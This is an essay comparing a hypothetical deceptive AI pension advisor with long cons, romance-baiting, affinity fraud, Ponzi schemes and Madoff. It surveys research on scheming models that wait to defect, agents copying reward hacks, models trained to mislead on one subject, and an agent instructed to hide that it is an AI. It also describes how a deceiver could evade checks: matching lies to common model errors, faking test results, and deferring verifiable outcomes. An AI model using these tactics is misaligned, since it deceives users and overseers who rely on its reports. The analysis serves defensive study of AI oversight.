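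The post proposes paying such models to reveal their aims and cooperate. A weak model that expects replacement "might not have other good options", so it might accept. A stronger one probably would not, since it could hope to take more than anyone would offer. Such a deal gives the advisor a reason to stop waiting that does not involve harming anybody. But the model would have to believe that people would keep their promise, and it might fear that negotiating would expose its hidden aims. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests instructing honest models to negotiate as though they had hidden aims, so that a willingness to negotiate would not be evidence of such aims.

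Some misaligned AIs would have no reason to wait. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes a model that wants a high score in training for its own sake from one that seeks a high score as a means to something else. A model that cared only about its score on the present task would not give up any of that score for a larger gain later. Its *d* in the waiting condition would be zero, and it would cheat whenever cheating raised the score, as readily on small tasks as on large ones.

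Rewarding treachery does not guarantee that a system will learn it. In a research programme on hidden flaws in AI, evaluators trained simple agents in environments that rewarded behaving well while observed and misbehaving later. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), none of the agents learned to do this through ordinary training, although the evaluators could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data or giving the agents examples to imitate. Those agents were far simpler than today's language models, which can reason about the future in words and would not have to discover the strategy by trial and error.

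If the tendency to pursue hidden aims develops gradually from one generation of models to the next, some models will probably have the aims before they have the judgment to wait. They might misread a test as a real opportunity, or overestimate their chances and act too soon. Developers could then catch clumsy deceivers before they faced skilful ones. But they would also have to find and remove the cause of the deception. If they only trained the next model not to repeat the mistake that gave its predecessor away, they might teach it to wait.

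## What long cons and affinity fraud show about winning trust

Swindlers gave up small sums to win larger ones long before economists modelled the strategy. In a *long con*, a swindler wins the victim's confidence over days, months or years before taking the main sum. The swindler sends the victim home to fetch more money, rather than taking only what the victim is carrying, as in a short con.

The linguist David Maurer interviewed American confidence men and described the ten stages of a con in *The Big Con* (1940). Romance-baiting, a present-day fraud in which criminals befriend strangers online and steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments, follows nearly the same order. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from such operations and five victims for their 2026 paper *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. The table compares the two frauds.

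| Maurer's stage | The long con in 1940 | Romance-baiting |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the mark up | Find a well-off victim | Text strangers in bulk and drop those who seem poor or sceptical |
| Playing the con | Gain the victim's confidence | Exchange friendly messages for weeks or months |
| Roping the mark | Introduce the victim to a second swindler, the "insideman" | Pass the victim to a senior specialist |
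| Telling the tale | Explain a dishonest way to make a large sum | Present a fake cryptocurrency platform as an opportunity |
| Giving the convincer | Let the victim make a substantial profit | Show early gains, and often let the victim withdraw real money |
| Giving the breakdown | Find out exactly how much the victim will invest | Judge the victim's wealth from their job and lifestyle, usually at the start |
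| Putting on the send | Send the victim home for the money | Press for larger and more urgent deposits |
| Taking off the touch | Take the money in a fake betting club or broker's office | Take the money through the fake platform |
| Blowing off | Get rid of the victim quietly | Invent fees and account freezes, then stop replying |
| Putting in the fix | Forestall action by the police | Secure protection from local authorities and launder the proceeds |

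### The convincer

Both frauds depend on the *convincer*, a small, real gain that a swindler allows the victim so that the victim will risk more. Maurer describes a forerunner in an early con built around a fixed boxing match. A swindler posing as a millionaire's resentful secretary told the victim that the millionaire's boxer had agreed to lose, and asked for help betting against the boxer. During the match the boxer's opponent collapsed, and a fake doctor pronounced him dead. Everyone fled before the police could come, and the swindlers took the victim's money. Buck Boatwright, who ran this con in Missouri and Kansas around 1900, improved it by slipping the victim several hundred dollars to start betting with, and later cons let the victim win first.

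A sensible person's main doubt about such a scheme is whether it pays out, and the convincer settles that doubt by paying the victim. But a genuine scheme would pay too, so the victim can't tell from the payment whether the scheme is a fraud. The convincer is also cheap for the swindlers. If they hope to take $75,000, a $1,000 convincer is worth paying as long as it raises their chance of success by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

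Romance-baiting can deceive even a careful victim in this way. Someone who invests a little, withdraws it and sees the money arrive has checked the platform against an independent source, their own bank. The pension trustees did the same when they compared their advisor's small recommendations with bank statements and market prices. Both checks are accurate for small sums. The romance-baiting victim finds out how the platform handles a large sum only after depositing one, when each attempt to withdraw it brings another invented fee.

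Maurer thought the victim's dishonesty was essential to the con. Victims believed they were cheating somebody else, so they could not complain without admitting it, and both con men and police estimated that about 90% never complained. Maurer relied heavily on criminals' accounts of themselves and repeated their maxim that "you can't cheat an honest man". Romance-baiting is evidence against the maxim, since its victims think they are making an ordinary investment with a friend's help.

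A later account, quoted in the blog post *Con artist terminology* (2021), keeps Maurer's order of stages but gives the victim a larger part. Maurer's breakdown is the stage when swindlers work out how much the victim will invest, while in the later account it is when the victim finds it hard to back out. By the end, victims mostly persuade themselves. Pension fund trustees could end up in a similar position without any manipulation. If they had let their investment staff go because the advisor was doing so well, they would have a strong reason to keep believing in it.

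### An AI agent in the trust-building role

Most of the labour in romance-baiting goes into winning trust. In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the about 300 staff found victims and kept up the conversations, working from scripts. Many of these workers are themselves victims of human trafficking. Senior staff take over once the victim trusts the person they have been writing to.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 scam insiders from late 2024 onwards. All of them reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had automated the whole fraud, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI.

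The researchers then tested whether an AI agent could win trust without a human operator. Their participants, mostly from a university community, agreed to chat on WhatsApp with two strangers for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One stranger was a person with six hours of training. The other was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both now well out of date. The researchers had told the agent to hide that it was an AI, and it made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. Both strangers followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

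Of the 22 people who finished, about ten (46%) did as the AI asked and about four (18%) did as the human asked. Participants also reported trusting the AI more overall (p = 0.007). Some were suspicious at times but accepted simple excuses, such as when the agent forgot somebody's name and apologised for being forgetful that day.

The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004). Its lead on reliability, which matters more in a financial advisor, was smaller and could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). One participant called the AI "a very good listener", but that is a poor reason to let an advisor invest a pension fund.

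The compliance figures also need caution. A gap of about six people is small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were doing the job as part of their normal duties and lacked a real scammer's months of practice. Installing a free app also risks far less than investing one's savings. The study shows that an AI can win affection and small favours when people direct it to, but it does not test whether an AI would do so for an aim of its own.

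Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 AI-written romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters for harmful content. The conversations covered only the stages before any money changes hands. Every alarm the filters raised was for an innocent remark. Meta's Llama Guard 3, one of the three, caught 98% of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain threats and demands. It could not detect romance-baiting because the trust-building messages are friendly and, read one at a time, harmless. A deceptive advisor's first 1,000 recommendations would be even harder to object to, because they would be good advice.

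### Affinity fraud

A swindler can avoid much of this work by using trust that already exists. An *affinity fraud* spreads through a group whose members trust one another, such as a church, an ethnic community or a circle of friends. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* on affinity fraud, the fraudster typically offers a fake investment or lies about important details, such as the investment's track record. Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit.

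The broadest evidence comes from *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015), which examined 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The schemes lasted 4.3 years on average, with a median of 3.1 years. The median scheme took in $14.7 million from 150 investors. In 46% of cases, the swindler had an affinity link with the victims or targeted elderly people. Family and friends were victims in 11% of schemes, members of the swindler's religion in 10% and members of the same ethnic group in 7%.

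Deason and colleagues conclude that affinity links make Ponzi schemes more successful, but their statistics support this only in the sense that schemes with such links lasted longer. Schemes that advertised in the mass media or on websites lasted about 40% less time than others. Affinity links did not reliably predict how much money a scheme raised or what share the swindler kept. The best predictor of the amount raised was whether the swindler paid people to bring in investors, and schemes with paid recruiters raised about 60% more.

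These figures cover only schemes that the SEC found and prosecuted. Victims who trust a swindler from their own church may be slow to complain, which would make the scheme last longer. If they never complain, the scheme won't appear in the data, so the true effect of affinity could be larger than the measured one.

### How honest praise replaced checking in WinCapita

WinCapita, a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008, shows in detail how trust passes from person to person. It called itself an investment club and claimed to profit first from betting on horses and later from trading currencies. It had more than 10,000 members, about 0.2% of Finland's population. To join, people needed an invitation from a member who knew them personally. Ville Rantala's *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2016) uses police interviews with over 3,000 members to trace who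 invited whom.

According to the police, only the founder, Hannu Kailajärvi, knew the full truth, so most members who recruited others sincerely believed in the club. They also had a financial motive, since they received €200 in credit for each new member and 20% of that person's supposed profits. But in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (2017), Rantala found that members who invited others invested more of their own money than those who didn't, by about 13% of a year's income.

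Members who invited others also had apparent results to show. Members could withdraw money after six months, and the median gap between an inviter joining and the person they invited joining was seven months, so most new members joined after their inviter had made a profit, at least on paper. By the end, investors had put in more than €104 million and taken out €89 million. Only 26.5% of those in Rantala's data had ever withdrawn anything, partly because most had joined in the last 15 months. Many of the gains that members praised were figures on a website that they had never tried to withdraw.

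An invitation from an honest friend was poor evidence that the WinCapita club was genuine. Before the fraud collapsed, members were as pleased with it as they would have been with a genuine club, so a friend's praise should hardly have changed a recruit's mind about whether WinCapita was a fraud.

Rantala suggests that people asked themselves whether they trusted the person telling them about the scheme, instead of the harder question of whether they trusted the scheme itself. Recruits put in more money when their inviter was richer, older or better educated than they were. None of those qualities had helped the inviter see how the club made its money. The recruits were not unusually naive either, since about 38% of them had completed higher education, compared with 28% of Finnish adults.

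Members also assumed that somebody else had checked. In September 2007 a television journalist suggested that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many members later told the police that the programme had strengthened their faith in the club. The authorities took no visible action, so these members concluded that they had looked into the club and found it legitimate. In fact the Finnish financial regulator had decided, on the information it had, that the club was outside its supervision.

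How easy the fraud was to uncover is debatable. The introduction to *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016), an Advisor Perspectives interview with Rantala, says that anyone who investigated the club's corporate structure should have uncovered the fraud easily, because behind the website was only a shell company in Panama. That judgment may partly reflect hindsight, since the company, the bank account and the website were in three different countries and the Finnish authorities struggled to get information about any of them. But a recruit, unlike the police, did not need evidence of a crime and only had to notice that the club would not show anyone its trades.

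### Recommendations and brands

Trust in an AI advisor can spread in much the same way. Suppose 1,000 pension funds use copies of the advisor, and each has had good results on 1,000 small decisions. Their trustees would recommend it to other funds in good faith, and with better reason than WinCapita's members had, because the funds' gains would be real. A newcomer would have more evidence of the advisor's competence, but perhaps none of its honesty. A single fund that had followed the advisor on a £500 million decision and later confirmed the result would be a more useful reference than these.

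When a developer replaces the model behind an advisor but keeps the product's name, users may trust the new model because of the old one's record. Romance-baiting operations arrange a similar handover deliberately, with a junior worker winning the victim's trust and a specialist then exploiting it. A developer has honest reasons for keeping the name, and the new model may well be better. But if the new model had a hidden aim that the old one lacked, it would start with trust it had not earned.

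### Why agreement between AI models is weak evidence

Trustees who distrusted recommendations might ask several other AI models about the loan company and feel reassured if they all agreed. How much that should reassure them depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If *N* estimates have errors of similar size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then averaging them is only as good as averaging a smaller number of independent estimates:

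effective number of estimates = *N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this correlation on questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. For answers from the same model, the correlation was 0.906, so 30 were worth about 1.1. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the correlation, and larger models might behave differently.

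Other evidence suggests that better models do not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. This overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell which model to believe.

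Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four were wrong, and GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with two of the Claude models more often than chance would explain. The models also tended to be confident in their shared mistakes. The test was small and exploratory, and the paper's warning that agreement is not itself evidence of correctness is slightly too strong, because the majority in the Colombian study was usually right. Agreement is some evidence, but much less than one would assume from the number of models.

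These studies concern honest mistakes. The trustees might catch a lie more easily, because if the advisor recommends the loan company knowing that it is unsound, an honest model of similar ability might work out the truth and disagree. A careful deceiver could avoid this by choosing lies that match other models' mistakes. If most models overvalue companies with a certain kind of accounts, it could recommend such a company, and the trustees would then hear the same falsehood from a second model that, like WinCapita's members, sincerely believed it. The deceiver could do this only when a common mistake suited its aim, which would limit the lies it could tell.

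### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work together can also pick up bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, but one test for each program was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. An agent could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent would fail the test or report the fault.

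When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still copied it, having learned a method that worked.

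Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, no agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat.

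Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When one teammate had cheated and the record did not show whether the work had been accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed that the cheating had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Agents often cited that acceptance as their reason, much as WinCapita's members took official silence for approval.

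The comparison with fraud is imperfect because WinCapita's recruiters didn't know they were spreading a fraud, whereas these agents had instructions that plainly forbade what they did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all of the tasks were programming problems. Taking a forbidden shortcut to pass a test is also very different from sharing a plan to betray someone. The result matters to the trustees mainly if they ask several AI agents to check the loan company and let the agents read each other's work. If one agent skipped a difficult check and the system accepted its report, the others might skip it too, and the trustees would see several approvals from agents that hadn't done the check.

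### Where the comparison with swindlers fails

A deceptive AI advisor doesn't have to look for victims as a swindler does, because pension funds seek out their own advisors. A fund also tells its advisor how much money it has and when it plans to invest, which the con men Maurer described needed a separate stage to discover. The advisor doesn't have to feign friendship either, because trustees will rely on software they find dull as long as it keeps being right about brokers and currencies.

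Winning trust would also take the advisor much less extra time and money. Romance-baiting operators drop people who reply slowly or keep raising doubts, because weeks of conversation take up a worker's time. Con men had to rent rooms and hire extras to play the customers of a fake brokerage. A deceptive advisor would build trust by doing the work its users had asked for, so it could spend two years winning over even a very sceptical board. It would need no accomplices, and the people who recommended it would be telling the truth about their results.

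Every long con ends with the swindlers taking money and having to get away. An AI advisor might want the loan company to have the £500 million even if the AI gained no money itself. It also would not have to disappear afterwards. Loan companies can fail through bad luck, so the trustees might keep asking the AI for advice even if this one failed.

In other respects the con man has the easier task. Con men controlled everything the victim saw inside the fake brokerage, including the other customers. The advisor has to be good at its job for two years, because it does not control the fund's bank or the currency markets. Con men also knew that the victim's money was real, whereas the advisor's £500 million decision might be a test.

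## Why Ponzi schemes collapse and a patient AI might not

The operator of a Ponzi scheme has to keep finding new money, because every deposit used to pay an old investor creates a debt to a new one. A deceptive AI advisor might have no such debts, in which case it could keep up its deception for much longer.

Suppose a scheme owes its investors £100 million and has already spent the money. It promises them 20% a year in cash, earns nothing and pays only from new deposits. In the first year it needs £20 million of new deposits. These raise its debt to £120 million, so it needs £24 million the next year. The table shows how the sums grow, in millions of pounds, if nobody withdraws principal (the money they put in) and the operator takes nothing more.

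| Year | Owed at the start | New deposits needed | Owed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| 6 | 249 | 50 | 299 |
| 11 | 619 | 124 | 743 |
| 21 | 3,834 | 767 | 4,601 |

If *D* is the debt at the start and *r* the promised rate, then:

new deposits needed in year *n* = *D* × *r* × (1 + *r*)ⁿ⁻¹

A Ponzi scheme can last longer if it promises less. If this scheme could never attract more than £124 million a year, it could pay 20% for 11 years, or 10% for 27 years. Moore, Han and Clayton's *The Postmodern Ponzi Scheme* examined data on 1,576 online schemes and found that those that offered lower interest, or made investors leave their money in for longer, tended to last longer. But the median scheme lasted only 28 days. About half promised more than 10% a day, and at that rate the deposits a scheme needs double every week or so.

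The table understates the new deposits a real scheme would need, because operators steal and investors withdraw principal. If the operator kept a tenth of each deposit, the scheme would need £165 million in new deposits in year 11. If the operator took nothing but investors withdrew a tenth of their principal every year, it would need £186 million. The scheme needs less cash when investors leave their profits in, because it only has to report those profits on a statement. However, their balances still grow by 20% a year, so the original £100 million becomes a debt of £619 million after ten years even if nobody else invests.

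In theory, a fund that promises more than it earns can stay solvent. *The mathematics of Ponzi schemes* (Artzrouni, 2009) works out when this happens from the promised rate, the fund's actual return, and the flows of deposits and withdrawals. The scheme in the table earns nothing, so its deposits have to grow by 20% a year indefinitely. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) compares investor populations that grow at a constant rate, level off, or spread like an epidemic. Only growth at a constant rate could keep this scheme going, and no real population can grow that way forever.

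Most schemes would fail long before they ran out of people, because a loss of confidence reduces deposits and increases withdrawals at the same time. Suppose that in year 11 a newspaper article leads a quarter of the investors to ask for their principal. The scheme now needs £155 million on top of the £124 million it already had to find. But potential depositors have read the article too, so no new money comes in, and the scheme misses its next payment after ten years of paying everyone on time.

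Something similar happened to Charles Ponzi, who promised Bostonians a 50% return within 90 days from trading in postal coupons. *A Model of Charles Ponzi* (Barlevy and Xavier, 2025) recounts that in August 1920 his press agent sold the *Boston Post* information that he was insolvent. The resulting article set off a run on his company, and he soon surrendered to the authorities.

### Trust that peaks before the collapse

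Barlevy and Xavier model an operator who may be genuine or an imposter. Investors have the same amount to invest in each period, while an imposter's debts keep growing, so an imposter must eventually default. If investors refused to be the last ones in, the people before them would refuse as well. In the model they invest anyway, because a scheme that has survived for so long is probably genuine, and so their trust is highest when a fraud is closest to collapse.

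Early investors are sceptical, but they take part because they expect even an imposter to pay them, using money from the next group. Their scepticism also keeps the scheme going, because if everyone believed the operator from the start, the first deposits would be so large that an imposter would do better to steal them at once.

Satisfied customers can be poor judges of a fraud. Several websites tracked online schemes by investing small sums of their own and reporting when the payments stopped. Moore and colleagues found that a week before a scheme collapsed, its users gave it an average rating of 60%, while the trackers gave it 22%. The users weren't necessarily fooled, since anyone with money in a scheme has a reason to praise it to newcomers.

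### Madoff's unchecked record

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme. His customers had $64.8 billion with him, according to their last statements, from November 2008. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and to limit both losses and gains with options, which are rights to buy or sell at a fixed price.

According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York in *Securities Investor Protection Corporation v. Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities LLC*, Madoff's staff produced the results by looking up past share prices, choosing trades that would have earned between 10% and 17% a year, and typing them into an old computer that printed the statements. If a set of trades did too well or too badly, they changed it. They sometimes made mistakes, such as recording a sale of Merck shares at $44.61 on a day when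 the price never rose above $43.42.

Madoff put customers' money into a bank account and never invested it as he claimed. The only verifiable transactions were deposits and withdrawals. Customers who asked for money received it, which seemed to confirm that their profits were real. After the collapse, the court ruled that customers could claim only what they had paid in minus what they had taken out.

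The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) concluded that the SEC could have uncovered the fraud at any time from June 1992. Inspector General H. David Kotz told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints and carried out three examinations and two investigations (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). A 2005 complaint titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud" listed about 30 warning signs. Yet the SEC never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party.

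The SEC came close to catching Madoff several times. In 1992 it suspected that one of his associates was running a Ponzi scheme, and learned that the associate had given all the money to Madoff to invest. It made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, but apparently did not consider that Madoff might have taken the cash from other clients. Its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, a central custodian of American shares, but accepted copies from Madoff instead of asking the company.

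In 2004 and 2005, two SEC offices examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. One team drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but never sent it because reviewing the data would take too long. In the other examination, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades reported no activity in his account for the period in question, and the official who received the reply did not follow up. Investigators in the case that began in 2006 learned that Madoff had held no options on a particular date, but took no further steps.

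When Madoff gave SEC investigators his account number at the depository in May 2006, he thought it was "game over" (Insurance Journal, 2009), and he was astonished when nobody checked.

The failed investigations then helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his business, which reassured them much as official silence had reassured WinCapita's members. Several private firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents. The SEC already had two replies that contradicted Madoff's account of his trading, so Kotz's criticism does not rest on hindsight alone.

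Madoff's scheme collapsed in December 2008, during the financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2008), Madoff told a senior employee that clients had asked to withdraw about $7 billion. A few days later he admitted that the business had been insolvent for years and that he had $200–300 million left, or three to four cents for each dollar that clients wanted. A *redemption*, an investor's demand for the money back, tests whether the reported gains exist, so clients who only needed cash could expose the fraud without suspecting it.

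### A good record has nothing to repay

Unlike Madoff, the pension trustees' advisor has 1,000 good recommendations behind it that produced real gains, which the trustees would find if they counted the fund's money tomorrow. An investigator could confirm every trade with the bank and the brokers. The next good recommendation would also be no harder for the advisor than the last one, whereas the Ponzi scheme's payment in year 11 was six times as large as its first.

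Barlevy and Xavier track an imposter's reputation and what it owes to earlier investors. A Ponzi operator's debts grow with its reputation, but a deceptive advisor that has given good advice has the reputation without the debts. Barlevy and Xavier also discuss related models in which the deceiver is always solvent. It too behaves well until its reputation is high enough and then exploits it, but no debt forces it to stop.

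Their imposter also faces a fixed chance of exposure in each period. If that chance were 5% a year, it would have about a 60% chance of going undetected for ten years. A Ponzi scheme would eventually collapse under its growing debts even if there were no chance of exposure. A deceptive advisor with a real record risks exposure and replacement, and both depend on what people do. Its record will not eventually expose it if the trustees simply wait.

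The betrayal itself can create a hidden debt. Suppose the loan company promises the fund 8% a year but earns nothing. It could pay £40 million a year out of the fund's own £500 million, and after seven years it would still have £220 million. After seven years of punctual payments, the trustees might conclude that the advice had been excellent. If the advisor only wanted the company to have the money for a while, what happened next would not matter to it. If it wanted to keep the trustees' trust for another betrayal, it would have to explain the loss or hide it, and its position would be more like Madoff's.

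### When an AI would face the same problem

An AI advisor would be more like a Ponzi scheme if it faked results that later work had to build on. Suppose the trustees ask it to improve the model that predicts how much cash the fund will need, and let it test its own changes. Every month it falsely reports that the average error has fallen by another 2%. After two years, the reported error is 38% below its starting point, but the real error hasn't changed. The gap between them corresponds to a Ponzi scheme's debt, and it grows with each report.

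Each false report also limits what the advisor can say next. It can't report an honest result in month 25 without revealing that its earlier reports were wrong. If the trustees hold less cash because they believe the model has improved, the first month of unusually high pension payments may expose the problem. AI agents can build up a gap between reported and real results without meaning to, as those in *Open-Endedness Bench* did when they based later experiments on improvements that were not real.

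An advisor can also hide a growing gap between reported and real value by giving advice whose outcome is years away, especially if it supplies the valuations in the meantime. Suppose that at the start of each year the fund buys £50 million of shares in private companies that it cannot sell for ten years. The advisor reports that the shares gain 10% a year, but they are worth only what the fund paid. After five years the reported value is £86 million too high, and after ten years it is £377 million too high. The trustees will discover this when they try to sell.

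Both kinds of deception could last longer than a Ponzi scheme. Madoff could easily invent trades, but he had to find real cash whenever a customer asked to withdraw money. An AI that controlled the tests would only have to make up another number each month, and the private shares require no payment for ten years. Either fraud could therefore continue until an outsider measured the results, however large the gap between the reported and true figures had become.

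The gap between what an AI agent reports and what it has achieved can also close. Ponzi began with what looked like a real opportunity, since a postal coupon from Italy bought more postage in America than it cost. When he couldn't trade on a large enough scale, he started paying investors with other investors' money. An AI agent that faked an improvement might achieve it a month later, and anyone who checked after that would find nothing wrong with the current model. To catch the deception, someone would have to compare each report with what the model could do when the report was made.

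### What would count as a redemption

With an AI advisor, the equivalent of a redemption is demanding a result that the user can check now using something the advisor doesn't control. The trustees could run the cash-flow model on last month's figures, which the advisor has not seen. They could also test the shares' value by selling some to an unrelated buyer, if the terms allow it.

Paying small withdrawals is weak evidence that a fund is honest, because the operator of a Ponzi scheme can use anyone's deposit to pay anyone else. Madoff honoured withdrawals for years. A faked test result is harder to cover up, because a genuine result from another experiment can't replace it. If an AI had faked 5% of 1,000 test results and the trustees repeated 60 of them chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, but they would probably find none if the AI chose which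 60 to repeat.

How much a user can demand depends on the kind of advice.

| Kind of advice | What the user can check now | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation or mathematical proof | Whether a separate program confirms it | Whether it answers the right question |
| A piece of software | How it handles cases the advisor has not seen | How it behaves in rare conditions |
| A currency purchase | The bank statement and that day's market prices | Very little |
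| The value of a private company | What an unrelated buyer would pay for a small stake | Whether the rest would fetch the same price |
| A forecast for next month | Nothing yet, but events will settle it soon | How good the advisor is at longer forecasts |
| A career move or a 20-year investment | The reasons given, and perhaps some early signs | The outcome, and what the alternative would have brought |

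An honest advisor can also fail such a test, because it cannot prove today that its forecast for 2040 is right, just as a sound bank that has made 20-year loans could not repay all its depositors tomorrow. If the trustees accepted only advice they could check at once, they would have no help with most of their long-term decisions, which matter most to a pension fund.

The trustees could instead ask the advisor to break a distant forecast into steps, for instance by predicting how many of the loan company's borrowers will pay on time in the next six months. This would help expose an advisor that had guessed or made an honest mistake. But a deceptive advisor could predict the first six months accurately and mislead the trustees only about the seventh year.

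Withdrawals can expose a fabricated record because the reported gains may not be there to pay out. The deceptive advisor's 1,000 good results are real, so checking them would not expose it. The trustees would have to check its recommendation of the loan company before paying. That recommendation is among the harder kinds to check, because the company has no market price and its first large loans don't fall due for seven years. The trustees could invest the £500 million and ask for £25 million back a month later, but a successful withdrawal would not show that the company was sound, because even a company that had never made a loan could return that much out of the fund's own money.

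## What is known about deception and patience in AI systems

A real AI system could behave like the pension trustees' imaginary advisor only if it were able and inclined to do five things: deceive people, stay accurate on most subjects while misleading on a few, tell a test from a real decision, pursue an aim for a long time, and give up small gains for a larger one later. Ability and inclination need separate evidence, because a model that lies when a researcher tells it to may not be inclined to lie otherwise.

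*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines a message as deceptive if it gives people a belief that differs from the system's own and leads them to act in a way that benefits the system. The definition doesn't mention intention, which avoids arguments about whether a model can intend anything, but it is hard to apply to a patient advisor. For two years, everything the advisor told the trustees about bonds and currencies was true, and their only false belief was about the advisor.

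### Deceiving people without an order to

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, had four fairly small language models act as financial advisors who earn commission. Each round represented a month. The advisor saw the expected return, risk and commission of every product, while a simulated client saw only general descriptions. The client could follow the advice or pay for a second opinion, which left the advisor with no commission. In every round, the product with the highest commission was the worst for the client. In one example, that product paid the advisor $3,500, while municipal bonds with a higher expected return and lower risk paid $120.

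The advisor's instructions were to maximise its commissions, with no mention of deception. Each of the four models recommended the worst product in some runs. Merrill and Srivastava kept equal numbers of honest and deceptive runs for analysis, so their figures do not show how often the models deceived clients.

They also looked for the point at which a model settled on deception. They cut off its written reasoning after various sentences, let the model finish 50 times from each point, and identified sentences that raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. In the advisor task, 64.5% of the smallest model's deceptive runs contained such a sentence, compared with 2.2% of the largest model's. An observer reading the largest model's reasoning would therefore seldom have found a single sentence that made deception much more likely.

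The researchers gave the model its aim here by telling it to be self-interested. Anthropic describes other simulations in which models acted on their own motives against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another AI model or steering a human colleague. Anthropic tested models from six developers, but these case studies don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Accurate on most subjects, misleading on one

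People can train a model to mislead users on one subject and stay mostly accurate on the rest. Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, did this with geography, history, science, music and films. They counted an answer as deceptive if it was wrong and the original model had answered the same question correctly.

| Model | Deceptive answers on the chosen subject | Deceptive answers on other subjects |
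|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.3% | 4.4% |

If 1% of a user's questions were on the chosen subject, GPT-4o mini would be wrong on about 5.5% of all questions instead of 4.6%, and a user who counted only total errors would hardly notice. But none of these models could have produced the trustees' record. An advisor with a 3% error rate would get 1,000 answers right in a row less than once in ten trillion attempts.

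All four models are now old, and the questions were trivia. The models also decided when to mislead based on the subject of the question. The trustees' advisor would instead have to judge how much money was at stake, though that may be no harder.

The training had a side effect that might help expose a crude deceiver. Versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned false trivia also gave more offensive answers to provocative questions. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average rose from 0.18 to 0.26 and Gemini's from 0.20 to 0.32. Nobody knows whether a model that developed a hidden aim in another way would show similar signs.

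### Honesty that depends on the reward

Models learn partly from graders, automated systems that score their work during training. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader rewards honesty, such a model looks exactly like an honest one.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

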